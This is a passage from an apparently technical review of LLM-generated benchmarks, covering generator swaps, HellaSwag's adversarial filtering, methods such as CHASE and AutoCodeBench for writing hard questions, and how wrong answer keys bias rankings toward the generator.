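Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new scenarios from the same prompt, and 17 passed the checks. Eight open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered nine questions about each new scenario. They scored 73.4% on average, compared with 74.8% on the original 97 scenarios.

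Hussain and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.93, but calculating it from their published overall accuracies gives 0.83. Five of the eight models keep the same rank. The other three are among the four strongest, which were within 1.1 points of one another on the original scenarios. This is weak evidence in favour of the older generator on ranking.

The overall average hardly moved because gains on some questions roughly cancelled out losses on others. One question asks whether sharing the information would be appropriate, and the right answer is always no. The models averaged 76.9% on this question with the original scenarios and 94.1% with Claude's, and all eight improved. One of the benchmark's main findings is that five of the eight scored below 77% on this question, but the lowest score on Claude's scenarios was 82.4%. On a different question, about what the shared data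 would reveal about other people, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from at least 56% to 23.5%.

Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each of the 17 scenarios is worth six points on a question and the swap used only one wording of each question, where the main benchmark used five. Still, small models look poor at judging whether to share personal data on the original benchmark and quite good at it on the second version. Perhaps Claude wrote more blatant breaches of privacy.

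*Synthetic Hospital* provides a cleaner example, because its answer key comes from structured patient data and stays the same however the notes are worded. When GPT 5.3 rewrote notes written by Kimi 2.5, the retrieval scores of all four models shifted in the same direction, by 0.058 to 0.144. A uniform shift doesn't affect which model ranks best, but it can change whether a model meets a hospital's minimum score.

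### A difference in quality, according to another model

ERQA-Plus comes closest to showing that one generator is better than another. A generator writes questions about an image, a judge model scores each question from 0 to 10, and a reviser rewrites the poor ones over several rounds. Yang and Fernando compared GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that works with images, as generators on 300 questions. Qwen3-VL-32B was the reviser in both cases, and Gemini 3 Pro was the judge. GPT-4o's questions needed fewer revisions and had higher scores in every round.

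The judge, Gemini, is the weak point. When people rated 300 questions on the same scale, Gemini's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and were off by 2.4 points on average. Yang and Fernando say that such judges are not good enough to work alone. Averaging over many questions removes random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias toward GPT-4o's phrasing.

No test-takers answered either set, so it is also unknown whether GPT-4o's higher scores would have meant a better ranking of test-takers. In BenchMaker, the validity score peaked while the correlation with the human test was still well below its final value.

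### Other swaps from the second half of 2026

The strongest evidence that generators are interchangeable comes from *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from a retailer's documents and databases. Qwen3.6-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 560 questions. The three resulting rankings had a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, of 0.987, which corresponds to an average ρ of 0.98. No model family had a significant advantage on its own questions. Agreement was easier to reach because the test-takers differed widely, with one scoring 21% and another 47% on the same questions, but 560 questions per generator is also a better basis for comparison than 17 or 100 scenarios.

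However, averages can hide large effects on single models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents using live software services, models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks generated by their own family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. It is clearly second on the leaderboard with 50.3%, but without its family's tasks it would be level with the third-place model.

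*EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a counterexample. It measures whether models can tell a test from genuine use, so it needs transcripts that look like genuine use. Six models each wrote such transcripts, and all six then estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. The generator's identity should not have affected these estimates, but it explained 11% of their variance and could change how the models ranked. The likely reason is that this test is about the text itself, and some models' imitations of real conversations are easier to spot than others'. A question about an alloy's melting point, by contrast, has the same answer whoever writes it. Self-bias was not the cause, since the average estimate was nearly the same for transcripts from a model's own family (0.498) as for those from other families (0.521).

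A generator can also supply only the reference answers. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), which tests open-ended writing in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, scores responses against a pool of answers from several model families. Scoring against 40 answers per question from a single family produced almost the same ranking of the 19 tested models as using the full pool, with correlations of at least 0.95. Some agreement is inevitable because the full pool includes that family's answers.

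The retail benchmark and the four full swaps all used large or fairly large generators, so they don't show how well a model with three or eight billion parameters would do. The smallest generator was Qwen3-VL-32B, used in the one swap that had no test-takers. The weakest generator whose ranking of test-takers was checked was probably Qwen2.5-72B. These results fit the earlier finding that mid-sized generators keep up with the strongest ones when they have documents to work from.

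### What human review can hide

IndustrialKnowEval screened Qwen-Plus's and Claude's questions differently, so its comparison was not purely between the two models. Qwen-Plus's questions came from the finished benchmark, after automatic checks and human reviewers had removed a tenth of its output at these levels and revised some of the rest. Claude's 300 questions went through a simpler automatic check, which led to one correction, and three experts then accepted all of them. At Qwen-Plus's removal rate, about 30 would have been removed.

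The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the checks differed, but they suggest that Claude wrote cleaner questions and that the reviewers had corrected for the difference before any test-taker saw the Qwen-Plus set. Comparing generators after review tests each one together with its reviewers, so it can show that a cheaper generator is good enough with human review, but not that it would be good enough alone.

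In MM-ToolSandBox, by contrast, the official scenarios were checked more thoroughly than the second generator's. Every official scenario, generated by Gemini, had passed a trial in which a strong agent had to complete the task after being given the expected result. People then inspected 300 scenarios, corrected about 50 and discarded 42. GPT-5.4's 100 scenarios had neither check. If they were as faulty as Gemini's were before people inspected them, about 30 needed correcting or discarding, which could easily explain why all four agents scored lower on them. Ma and colleagues rightly decline to interpret the drop.

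To compare the two generators fairly, researchers would score both sets of questions before and after review and report how many items the reviewers removed from each. The scores before review would show what the generator contributes, and the removal rates would show how much extra time reviewers spend when the generator is weaker.

### When the generator is withdrawn

Companies regularly retire the models they host, which makes these experiments hard to repeat exactly. Wang and colleagues tested the September 2025 version of Qwen-Plus in their main benchmark and also used it to score the open-ended answers. By the time they swapped generators, they could no longer access that version, so they tested the December version on both sets of questions. If the September version also wrote the original questions, nobody outside Alibaba can now extend the benchmark with the same generator.

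Four smaller Qwen models had also disappeared from the provider's service, so they had to be left out of the swap. Their weights are public, though, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run them. This is a reason to use an open generator for a benchmark that its owners want to refresh every year, even if a hosted one is somewhat better.

When a hosted generator is no longer available, its questions remain usable, but developers lose the ability to add new items that match them or to check how they were made. Developers can prepare by trying an open replacement while the hosted model is still available. *UNMASK* (2026) did so for a related task, a pipeline that looks for superficial cues that text classifiers rely on. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b required no code changes, took about 32 minutes and cost roughly $3. The two generators proposed a similar number of candidate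 cues (625 and 597), and a third model judged that eight of the ten best were the same.

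## Can a model write questions harder than it can answer?

Engineering questions got no harder when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Qwen-Plus as the generator. But in a 2019 experiment that held the source text and the filter constant, a better generator produced a much harder test. The researchers ran the experiment to find out why a model had beaten the SWAG benchmark so quickly.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

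*SWAG* (2018) tests everyday reasoning with multiple-choice questions made from video captions. Each question gives a caption and asks which of four endings is the most likely next event. In one item, reprinted in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right ending is the video's real next caption, so the generator only had to write the wrong ones.

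That generator was an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of language model. SWAG used it to write far more endings than needed, then chose among them by adversarial filtering. Each round of filtering trains a classifier on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaces the generated endings it easily spots in the rest of the data. The rounds continue until the classifier's accuracy stops falling. SWAG's classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from 60% almost to chance.

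People answered 88% of SWAG's questions correctly, and the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly. Soon afterwards, BERT, a language model from Google, scored more than 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had largely learned to recognise the LSTM's writing. When they hid the opening caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%.

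They then compared two generators on the same video captions, with BERT itself as the classifier in the filter. With the LSTM's endings, the filter never brought BERT's accuracy below about 75%. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that the generator can determine difficulty, but some of the extra difficulty came from flawed questions. GPT wrote some "wrong" endings that were as plausible as the real one, and people got only 60% of the filtered caption questions right. Crowd workers then marked the endings that seemed realistic, and the researchers replaced them over several rounds. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's accuracy on the finished caption questions was about 52%.

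The finished benchmark, HellaSwag, also includes passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it, and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3%. In one item, a man takes out a sharpening stone and explains how to sharpen a knife. BERT chose the ending in which he smooths the stone with the knife. In the correct ending, he cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp the blade is.

HellaSwag's difficulty didn't last either. Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human level would take a billion hours on a graphics card of the time, unless methods or hardware improved. LMMarketCap, a site that collects benchmark scores, now calls the test saturated for frontier models and lists a top score of 96%. Leaked answers probably don't fully explain the high scores, because Claude 3.5 averaged 94% on the Chinese version in *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025). The last few percentage points also mean little,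 because *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found typos in HellaSwag, items with no good option, and items a model can answer without the context.

An experiment in the original paper hinted at this outcome. When a smaller BERT did the filtering, the larger BERT scored 63% on the how-to questions. Adversarial filtering makes a test hard for the filtering model and similar models, but much less hard for stronger ones.

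### Following the rules but losing difficulty

In HellaSwag, the generator wrote only the wrong options. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a model do all the work of human reading-test writers. They chose two human-made tests based on Wikipedia passages, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP questions require counting, comparing or calculating with quantities in the passage.

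Both tests also include edited versions of their items. In a CondaQA example, a fire has destroyed nearly everything a man owns, but not his guitar or car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In the edited passage the guitar burns too, so the answer changes. A test-taker gets credit for consistency only if it answers every version of an item correctly.

The only generator was GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when the work began. It did badly with the original crowd workers' instructions, so Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts. In the final procedure, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, and further model calls checked them against the annotation rules. The first question to pass every check went into the test. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. A list of nine kinds of reasoning had improved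 the DROP prompt, but a similar list drastically reduced validity for CondaQA, so the researchers had to develop the prompts for each test separately.

Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written questions without knowing which was which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. The figures for DROP were 81.2% and 78.1%. With about 32 pairs per test, the gaps were two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP, so generated and human-written questions were about equally valid by this measure.

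Five models took both versions. The generated versions contained only items that a researcher judged valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way. DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Test-taker | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
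| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Average | 74.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 81.6 |

The generated questions were easier by about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Consistency, the share of bundles that models answered entirely correctly, also rose more on DROP (from 34% to 53%) than on CondaQA (from 42% to 44%). Llama's consistency on CondaQA fell from 51% to 36%.

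The large DROP gap may be due more to the procedure than to who wrote the questions. The original DROP writers had to come up with questions that a reading model of the time couldn't answer. Gill and colleagues left this requirement out when generating their version, because questions written to defeat a model can become unnatural.

The human DROP questions in this sample were also unusually hard. On a larger set of human questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, only 7 and 4 points below their scores on the generated version. In addition, the agreement rule removed ambiguous questions from the generated versions but not from the human ones.

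Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't replace human ones even for ranking models. The CondaQA results fit that conclusion, with a rank correlation of −0.3 between the human and synthetic versions. But the five models scored within about 11 points of one another on the human version, and each score has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain much of the difference in rankings. On DROP, where the generated questions were far easier, the two versions rank the five models in exactly the same order. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly one time in 120. A test can be much easier and still rank models correctly, as long as it isn't so easy that they all score near the top.

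It is less clear why the generated questions were easier. Length alone can't be the reason, because the human CondaQA questions were significantly longer, while Majurski and Matuszek found that longer generated questions tended to be easier. Gill and colleagues suspect their own prompts, which split the writing into small steps with a check after each. This made the questions valid but may also have made them simple.

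### Why there might be a ceiling

*AutoBencher* gives the standard argument for a limit on difficulty. If the generator answers its own questions without outside help, they can't be harder than it can answer, so they can't test a stronger model.

That is somewhat too strong, because models solve some problems only part of the time. Suppose a generator writes 100 routine questions, which it answers correctly 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it answers correctly 20% of the time. It answers each question once to make the key, so 95 routine and 20 hard questions get a correct key. A perfect reviewer then removes the 85 questions with wrong keys. Hard questions now make up 17% of the test instead of half. The generator would score about 82% on this test, compared with 57.5% if the reviewer had corrected the wrong keys and kept all 200 questions.

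So the generator did write hard questions, but the reviewer removed most of them because their answer keys were wrong. Without the reviewer, 80% of the hard questions in the test would have had wrong keys. If correct answers came from another source, all 200 questions could stay. Three projects have each tried a different way to supply those answers.

### CHASE: building a long problem from short ones

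*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents CHASE, a method that starts with a simple problem and its answer, then adds to it. CHASE has versions for mathematics, questions about long documents, and programming.

For mathematics, the method starts with a school word problem from an existing test, such as one in which Jack had 9 pens and lost 5, so he has 4. The generator writes a continuation that uses this answer without stating it. In Patel and colleagues' example, Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, which gives 12. The next continuation might say that Jill gives half of hers to Sam, who then has 6. The finished problem includes all these steps but asks only how many pens Sam has, so the test-taker has to work out the 4 and the 12 first.

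The answer key is more reliable than the generator's own attempt at the whole problem would be, because other models check each continuation separately. Each check is about as hard as the original school problem, while the test-taker must get every step right in one go. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will finish two steps correctly 90% of the time but eight steps only 66% (0.95⁸). Errors in the key build up in the same way. If one continuation in a hundred is wrong and passes the checks, about 8% of eight-step problems will have a wrong key.

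GPT-4o mini wrote the mathematics problems, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B checked them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 65.4%. Patel and colleagues also directly prompted a model to make school problems harder. Gemini scored 85.7% on the resulting test, although 34 of the test's 100 problems had errors.

Filtering also made the problems harder. The pipeline produced about 1,500 mathematics problems, and Patel and colleagues discarded roughly three quarters of those that GPT-4o mini could solve, which left 500. These numbers and GPT-4o mini's final score of 48.4% imply that it could solve between 79% and 89% of the problems before filtering. Most of the difficulty for the generator therefore came from discarding easy problems.

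The direct-prompting test was filtered in the same proportion, so the filter can't explain why CHASE's problems were 18 to 29 points harder for the three strongest models. The chaining probably explains most of that gap. Still, CHASE's filter, like HeurekaBench's, keeps nearly all problems with wrong answer keys. If 3% of the original problems had wrong keys, about 7% to 9% of the final 500 would have them.

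In the document version, GPT-4o first wrote a question and its answer, then wrote long documents that scatter the parts of the answer among similar but irrelevant information. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.2% on this version. In the programming version, the test-taker must write a function that uses several others hidden in a large collection of code, and Gemini averaged 38.2%.

Patel and colleagues didn't compare generators. They used GPT-4o mini for mathematics and programming because so many drafts failed the checks that a larger model would have been slow and expensive. In programming, GPT-4o mini wrote 2,000 problems and 590 passed. A stronger generator might have needed fewer drafts, which would offset some of its higher price.

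All these scores are from early 2025, when the best test-takers were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mathematics problems need only basic arithmetic, so current models would probably score much higher on them.

### AutoCodeBench: writing the solution before the problem

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order of writing a programming problem. The generator, DeepSeek-V3, turns a piece of real code into a complete working program and then writes inputs for it. A computer runs the program on those inputs to get the outputs. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 writes the problem that the program solves.

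Suppose a program calculates library fines. The first two days are free, each further day costs 20 cents, and the maximum is $5. The generator picks 1, 10 and 60 days late as inputs, and the program returns $0, $1.60 and $5. The generator never has to do the arithmetic, and a test-taker's program passes if it gives the same three outputs.

Running the code guarantees that the expected outputs match the generator's solution, but not that they match the problem description. If the description omits the $5 maximum, a program that follows it correctly will return $11.60 for 60 days and fail. Chou and colleagues report that models often left necessary details out of their descriptions, so they gave the generator a list of things every description must include. Another DeepSeek model then compared each description with its tests.

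Six professional annotators still found only 87.6% of the problems they checked valid. They could see the second model's comments while judging, so they may have overlooked some of the faults it missed. The 12.4% fault rate is higher than BenchMaker's 7.5%, although a computer had produced every expected output.

AutoCodeBench has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. In August 2025 the best of more than 30 models, Claude Opus 4, solved 52.4%. Coding models have improved a great deal since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had reached 97% by September 2026. AutoCodeBench may therefore be much easier for current models than its original scores suggest.

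Here too, filtering made the set harder. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, tried every problem ten times, and Chou and colleagues discarded those it solved every time. In a sample of 3,600 problems, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.4% to 31.6%. Removing the problems that the second DeepSeek model found faulty then raised the score to 38.7%, so bad problems had accounted for several points of the apparent difficulty.

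The filter's own ability affected the result. Claude Opus 4 solved 40.3% of the Python problems but 80.3% of those in Elixir, a much less common language. The Elixir problems were translated from unused Python problems from the same pipeline, so they should have been about as hard before filtering. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to the filter model, which they say was bad at rare languages and failed even on easy problems in them, so those problems stayed in the test.

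DeepSeek-V3 was the only generator, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker model would have written equally hard problems. A weaker model would probably fail more often at the start, because its program has to run before it can supply any answers. It might also write less complete descriptions, which running the code wouldn't reveal.

### AutoBencher: giving the generator an article

AutoBencher's generator can read Wikipedia articles that the test-takers can't see. Unlike the other two methods, AutoBencher has results with and without this advantage, and with a different generator. The table shows these results for economics questions. Spread is the average distance between a model's score and the mean of all the models' scores.

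| Source of the economics questions | Best model's score | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-made tests | 94.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without articles | 100% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with articles | 67.9% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with articles | 40.9% | 3.4 |

When the generator had no articles to work from, the best models answered every question and the median model scored 95%, so the test was useless for comparing them. The best model missed about a third of the questions that the same generator wrote with articles.

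Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer and generally stronger model, lowered the best score by another 27 points. *AutoBencher* understates this difference when it calls Claude's questions "slightly better in difficulty". Chance seems unlikely to explain the drop, since a second run with GPT-4 Turbo chose a different topic and the best score was about 70%, close to the first run's. So the choice of generator mattered even though both generators could use the same encyclopedia. The generator still chooses which of an article's facts to ask about. However, human reviewers checked only GPT-4 Turbo's questions and found that 3.3% of those on economics were wrong, so some of the extra difficulty of Claude's questions may come from errors.

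AutoBencher also searches for difficult topics. In each of eight rounds, the generator receives a test-taker's scores on earlier topics and proposes new ones. In economics, the best score was 79.4% without this search and 67.9% with it. When people wrote questions on the topics the search found, their tests were also harder than the existing ones, so part of the difficulty comes from the topics.

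A science item shows a weakness of questions drawn from an article. It asks what happened to ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. The answer key says they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". That may be a correct statement from the article, but it doesn't describe what happened during the extinction. A test-taker who knows that most ammonoids died out in the main event could be marked wrong. The question is difficult partly because the test-taker has to guess which sentence the generator used.

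In mathematics, a program supplies the answer key, so the generator can write questions that require calculations it couldn't do reliably itself. One item is simple enough that it hardly needs a program: the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin, which is 1/12.

The test-takers were models from 2024 and earlier, working without tools. Many current models can search the web and run code, which would give them the same articles and programs as the generator. AutoBencher's questions can still test what a model knows unaided, but the generator loses its advantage in any test that allows tools. Tools reduce the advantage much less in AutoCodeBench, where the generator has a finished solution that the test-taker never sees. *AutoBencher* suggests other advantages that might last longer, such as giving the generator more computing time, or letting it browse the web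 at random and ask for something it happened to find, because a test-taker would find it much harder to reach the same page on purpose.

### Generators taking their own tests

Most of the generators also took the tests they had helped write, so their scores show directly whether a model can write questions harder than it can answer. DROP scores again include partial credit.

| Test | Generator | Source of the answers | Generator's score | Best score |
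|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | OpenAI's first GPT | The real next sentences | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| Generated CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | Human annotators | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Generated DROP | GPT-4 Turbo | Human annotators | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| CHASE, documents | GPT-4o | Answer written before the documents | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| CHASE, mathematics | GPT-4o mini | Chain of checked steps | 48.4 | 65.4 |
| AutoCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3 | Running the solution | 48.1 | 52.4 |
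| AutoBencher, economics without articles | GPT-4 Turbo | The generator's memory | about 100 | 100 |

A model can write questions it can't answer, as long as the correct answers don't depend on it solving the finished questions. GPT-4 Turbo got every question right when the correct answers came from its own memory, but it scored about 80% on reading questions that it had written and people had supplied the answers to.

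The filters lower some of these scores on purpose, especially in CHASE's mathematics test, which discarded problems that the generator solved. AutoCodeBench also reports a score from before any filtering, when DeepSeek-V3 solved only 47.1% of the sample of 3,600 problems, even though it had written a working solution to every one. Faulty descriptions must account for some of the failures, but probably not all of them, because more than half of the descriptions would have to be faulty.

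How hard the questions can be therefore depends mainly on how they are constructed. Hiding intermediate results, running code and supplying an article all let a generator ask questions it could not answer unaided. The filters then determine how many easy questions remain. Neither the construction methods nor the filters require the strongest available generator. GPT-4o mini wrote mathematics problems that the best models of early 2025 failed a third of the time.

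The generator has more influence on the parts of an item that the construction method leaves open. In HellaSwag, a better generator wrote wrong endings that BERT could no longer recognise by their style. In AutoBencher, a better generator chose harder facts from the same encyclopedia. In AutoCodeBench, the generator had to describe a program completely without giving the solution away. These parts are also the hardest to check automatically. A program can confirm that a function returns $5, but not that the description mentions the maximum.

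No program or document can settle the answers to some test questions, such as which legal strategy is best or what the main weakness of a research plan is. CHASE's document questions partly share this problem. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the generator, had to judge whether each supposedly irrelevant passage really was irrelevant, and GPT-4o then scored the test-takers' answers. GPT-4o's scoring agreed with the majority of three people 91% of the time, but that doesn't show that the answer key was complete.

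People can fill this gap as long as they can answer the questions. Gill and colleagues paid ordinary online workers $1,744 for 1,242 answers, about $1.40 each. Finding someone to answer a research-level question is much harder and more expensive. If the test-takers are better than the available experts, the generator's ability becomes a limit again.

It may be possible to get more information from easy questions instead of writing harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how models solved questions that they all got right, and used the differences to predict their results on harder ones. The transcripts of correct solutions contained information about ability that the scores no longer showed. But the method uses earlier models as its reference, so its predictions can fail when a new model works in a fundamentally different way.

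## Wrong answer keys and the advantage they give the generator

A generator that writes its answer key from memory can later gain marks for repeating its own mistakes, and better models can lose marks for answering correctly.

Experiments with several generators contradict the claim in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". That paper presents more than 57,000 engineering questions with reference answers from GPT-5 Mini. The noise formula from the BenchMaker experiment depends on the same assumption.

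### How large the advantage is

The researchers behind BenchMaker later measured this advantage. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call it self-bias. Because tests differ in difficulty, they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of K reference models on the same test:

R(M) = K × acc(M) / (acc(M₁) + … + acc(M_K)).

Self-bias is then

B(M) = R(M) on M's own test − R(M) on a human-made test.

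For example, if a model scores 77% on its own test and 70% on a human-made one, and the reference models average 70% on both, its self-bias is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each generated tests with BenchMaker and then took all of them. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, where the human-made test was MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, where it was MMLU-Pro. If the reference models average 70%, these figures equal about 7 and 4 percentage points.

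Some of the seven models had probably seen the human-made tests in training. A contamination check flagged two in mathematics and four in language understanding. Prior exposure would raise a model's R on those tests and make its self-bias look smaller, so the figures for individual models are doubtful. The averages are unaffected because the seven generators were also the reference models. Their R values on any one test average exactly 1, so the human-made test cancels out of the average.

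Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately. To test wrong labels, they had each model write new answer keys for human-made questions. To test question domain, they had o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword and answer each model's questions. To test style, they had each model reword human-made questions but kept the human answer keys.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
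|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Total, measured directly | 0.1032 | – | 0.0575 | – |

Each share is a percentage of the sum of the three parts, which in mathematics is a third larger than the total self-bias. The parts may overlap, and a model probably makes more mistakes on MATH's problems than on questions it chose and checked itself. The 67% is therefore a rough figure, but the share for wrong labels is so much larger than the others that they are very likely the main cause.

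Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys at least as often, on average, as with a key from a randomly chosen model. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question. With T models, the difference between the two rates of agreement is

(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

which can't be negative. The correct answer appears nowhere in the proof, so the advantage comes from consistency alone. A single model can still do worse with its own key. Suppose model 1 always answers A, while model 2 answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. Model 2 then matches its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) but model 1's key 60% of the time.

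Some benchmarks, such as *DynamicMCPBench* and *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), found almost no average advantage for the generator's family. This may be because few of the generator's errors reached the answer key, so repeating them gained it little.

### From a wrong key to a wrong ranking

Self-bias can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a generator puts the wrong answer in the key for 15% of its items. When it takes the test, it repeats its error on 60% of those items, while a stronger model matches the wrong key on only 10%. On the correctly keyed items, the generator scores 80% and the stronger model scores 88%. Overall, the generator scores 77% and the stronger model scores 76.3%.

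| Test-taker | Marks from correctly keyed items | Marks from wrongly keyed items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.85 × 80 = 68.0 | 0.15 × 60 = 9.0 | 77.0% |
| Stronger model | 0.85 × 88 = 74.8 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 | 76.3% |

The generator comes out ahead, although it is eight points worse on the sound items. If both models had matched the wrong keys equally often, as the noise formula assumes, the stronger model would have led by 6.8 points. The full expression for its lead has a second term:

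lead = (1 − K)(a − g) − K(m_g − m_a).

K is the share of wrongly keyed items, a and g are the accuracies of the stronger model and the generator on sound items, and m_a and m_g are the rates at which they match the wrong keys. Here the stronger model's measured lead is 6.8 − 7.5 = −0.7 points. A longer test from the same generator would make this estimate more precise without correcting it, and with enough items the generator's false lead would become statistically significant.

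Wrong keys are common enough for this to matter. Yuan and colleagues had o3-mini check the seven generators' mathematics keys. The last column below shows the lead a stronger model would need on sound items just to tie with the generator, given those results and the example's match rates of 60% and 10%.

| Generator | Key accuracy | Lead needed to tie, in points |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.927 | 3.9 |
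| GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.900 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.893 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.855 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.833 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.819 | 11.0 |

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, produced the most accurate keys, and Qwen-Plus, a hosted model from the same company, produced the least accurate. GPT-4o mini's keys were at least as accurate as GPT-4o's. With about 350 items per generator, chance could easily explain the gap between the two GPT models, but not the gap between QwQ-32B and Qwen-Plus. Key accuracy also depends on which questions a generator writes, since easy questions are easier to key correctly. The checker, o3-mini, comes from the same company as the GPT models and may make some of the same errors.

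The match rates in the example are assumptions, and the result depends on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard for MMLU, a four-option test, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection.

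Suppose the stronger model in the example is wrong on 40% of the wrongly keyed items, and on 60% of those it makes the same mistake as the generator. It then matches the wrong key 24% of the time, scores 78.4% and ranks first again. Shared errors reduce the generator's advantage over models that make the same mistakes. Wrong keys most penalize a model that has stopped making the common mistakes, even though a benchmark for frontier models is supposed to detect that improvement.

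When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for all the others, each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than its source and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. It also often raised the scores of models from the same company as the source. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so newer test-takers may share more of a generator's errors than older ones did.

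### Random errors do much less harm

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares random and systematic errors in MMLU answer keys. A key that was right only 60% of the time, with random wrong answers otherwise, preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B's answers, used as the key, were right 79% of the time but badly scrambled the ranking of the top ten models.

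In the worst case, a key from a weaker model reverses the ranking completely. If the generator answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, its key is wrong on the other 20. Test-taker A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85. Test-taker B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95. Against the generator's key, A loses 5 marks for its extra correct answers but gains 15 for the mistakes it shares with the generator, so it scores 95. B loses 15 marks and gains 5, so it scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when there are two answer options and every test-taker correctly answers all the questions the generator does.

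They also prove that a faulty key can rank models in the wrong order even when its marks agree with the true marks at a high rate. If the two agree on 95% of answers, a model's score can still be up to 5 points too high, and another's up to 5 points too low. Without further assumptions, the right order is guaranteed only when the true gap is more than 10 points, and the best models usually differ by a few points at most.

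This contrast matters when developers test how robust their rankings are. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated judge errors by randomly flipping labels 1,000 times, and the rankings stayed stable, with average Spearman correlations of 0.933 to 0.975. But the paper notes that stability under random flips doesn't rule out systematic bias.

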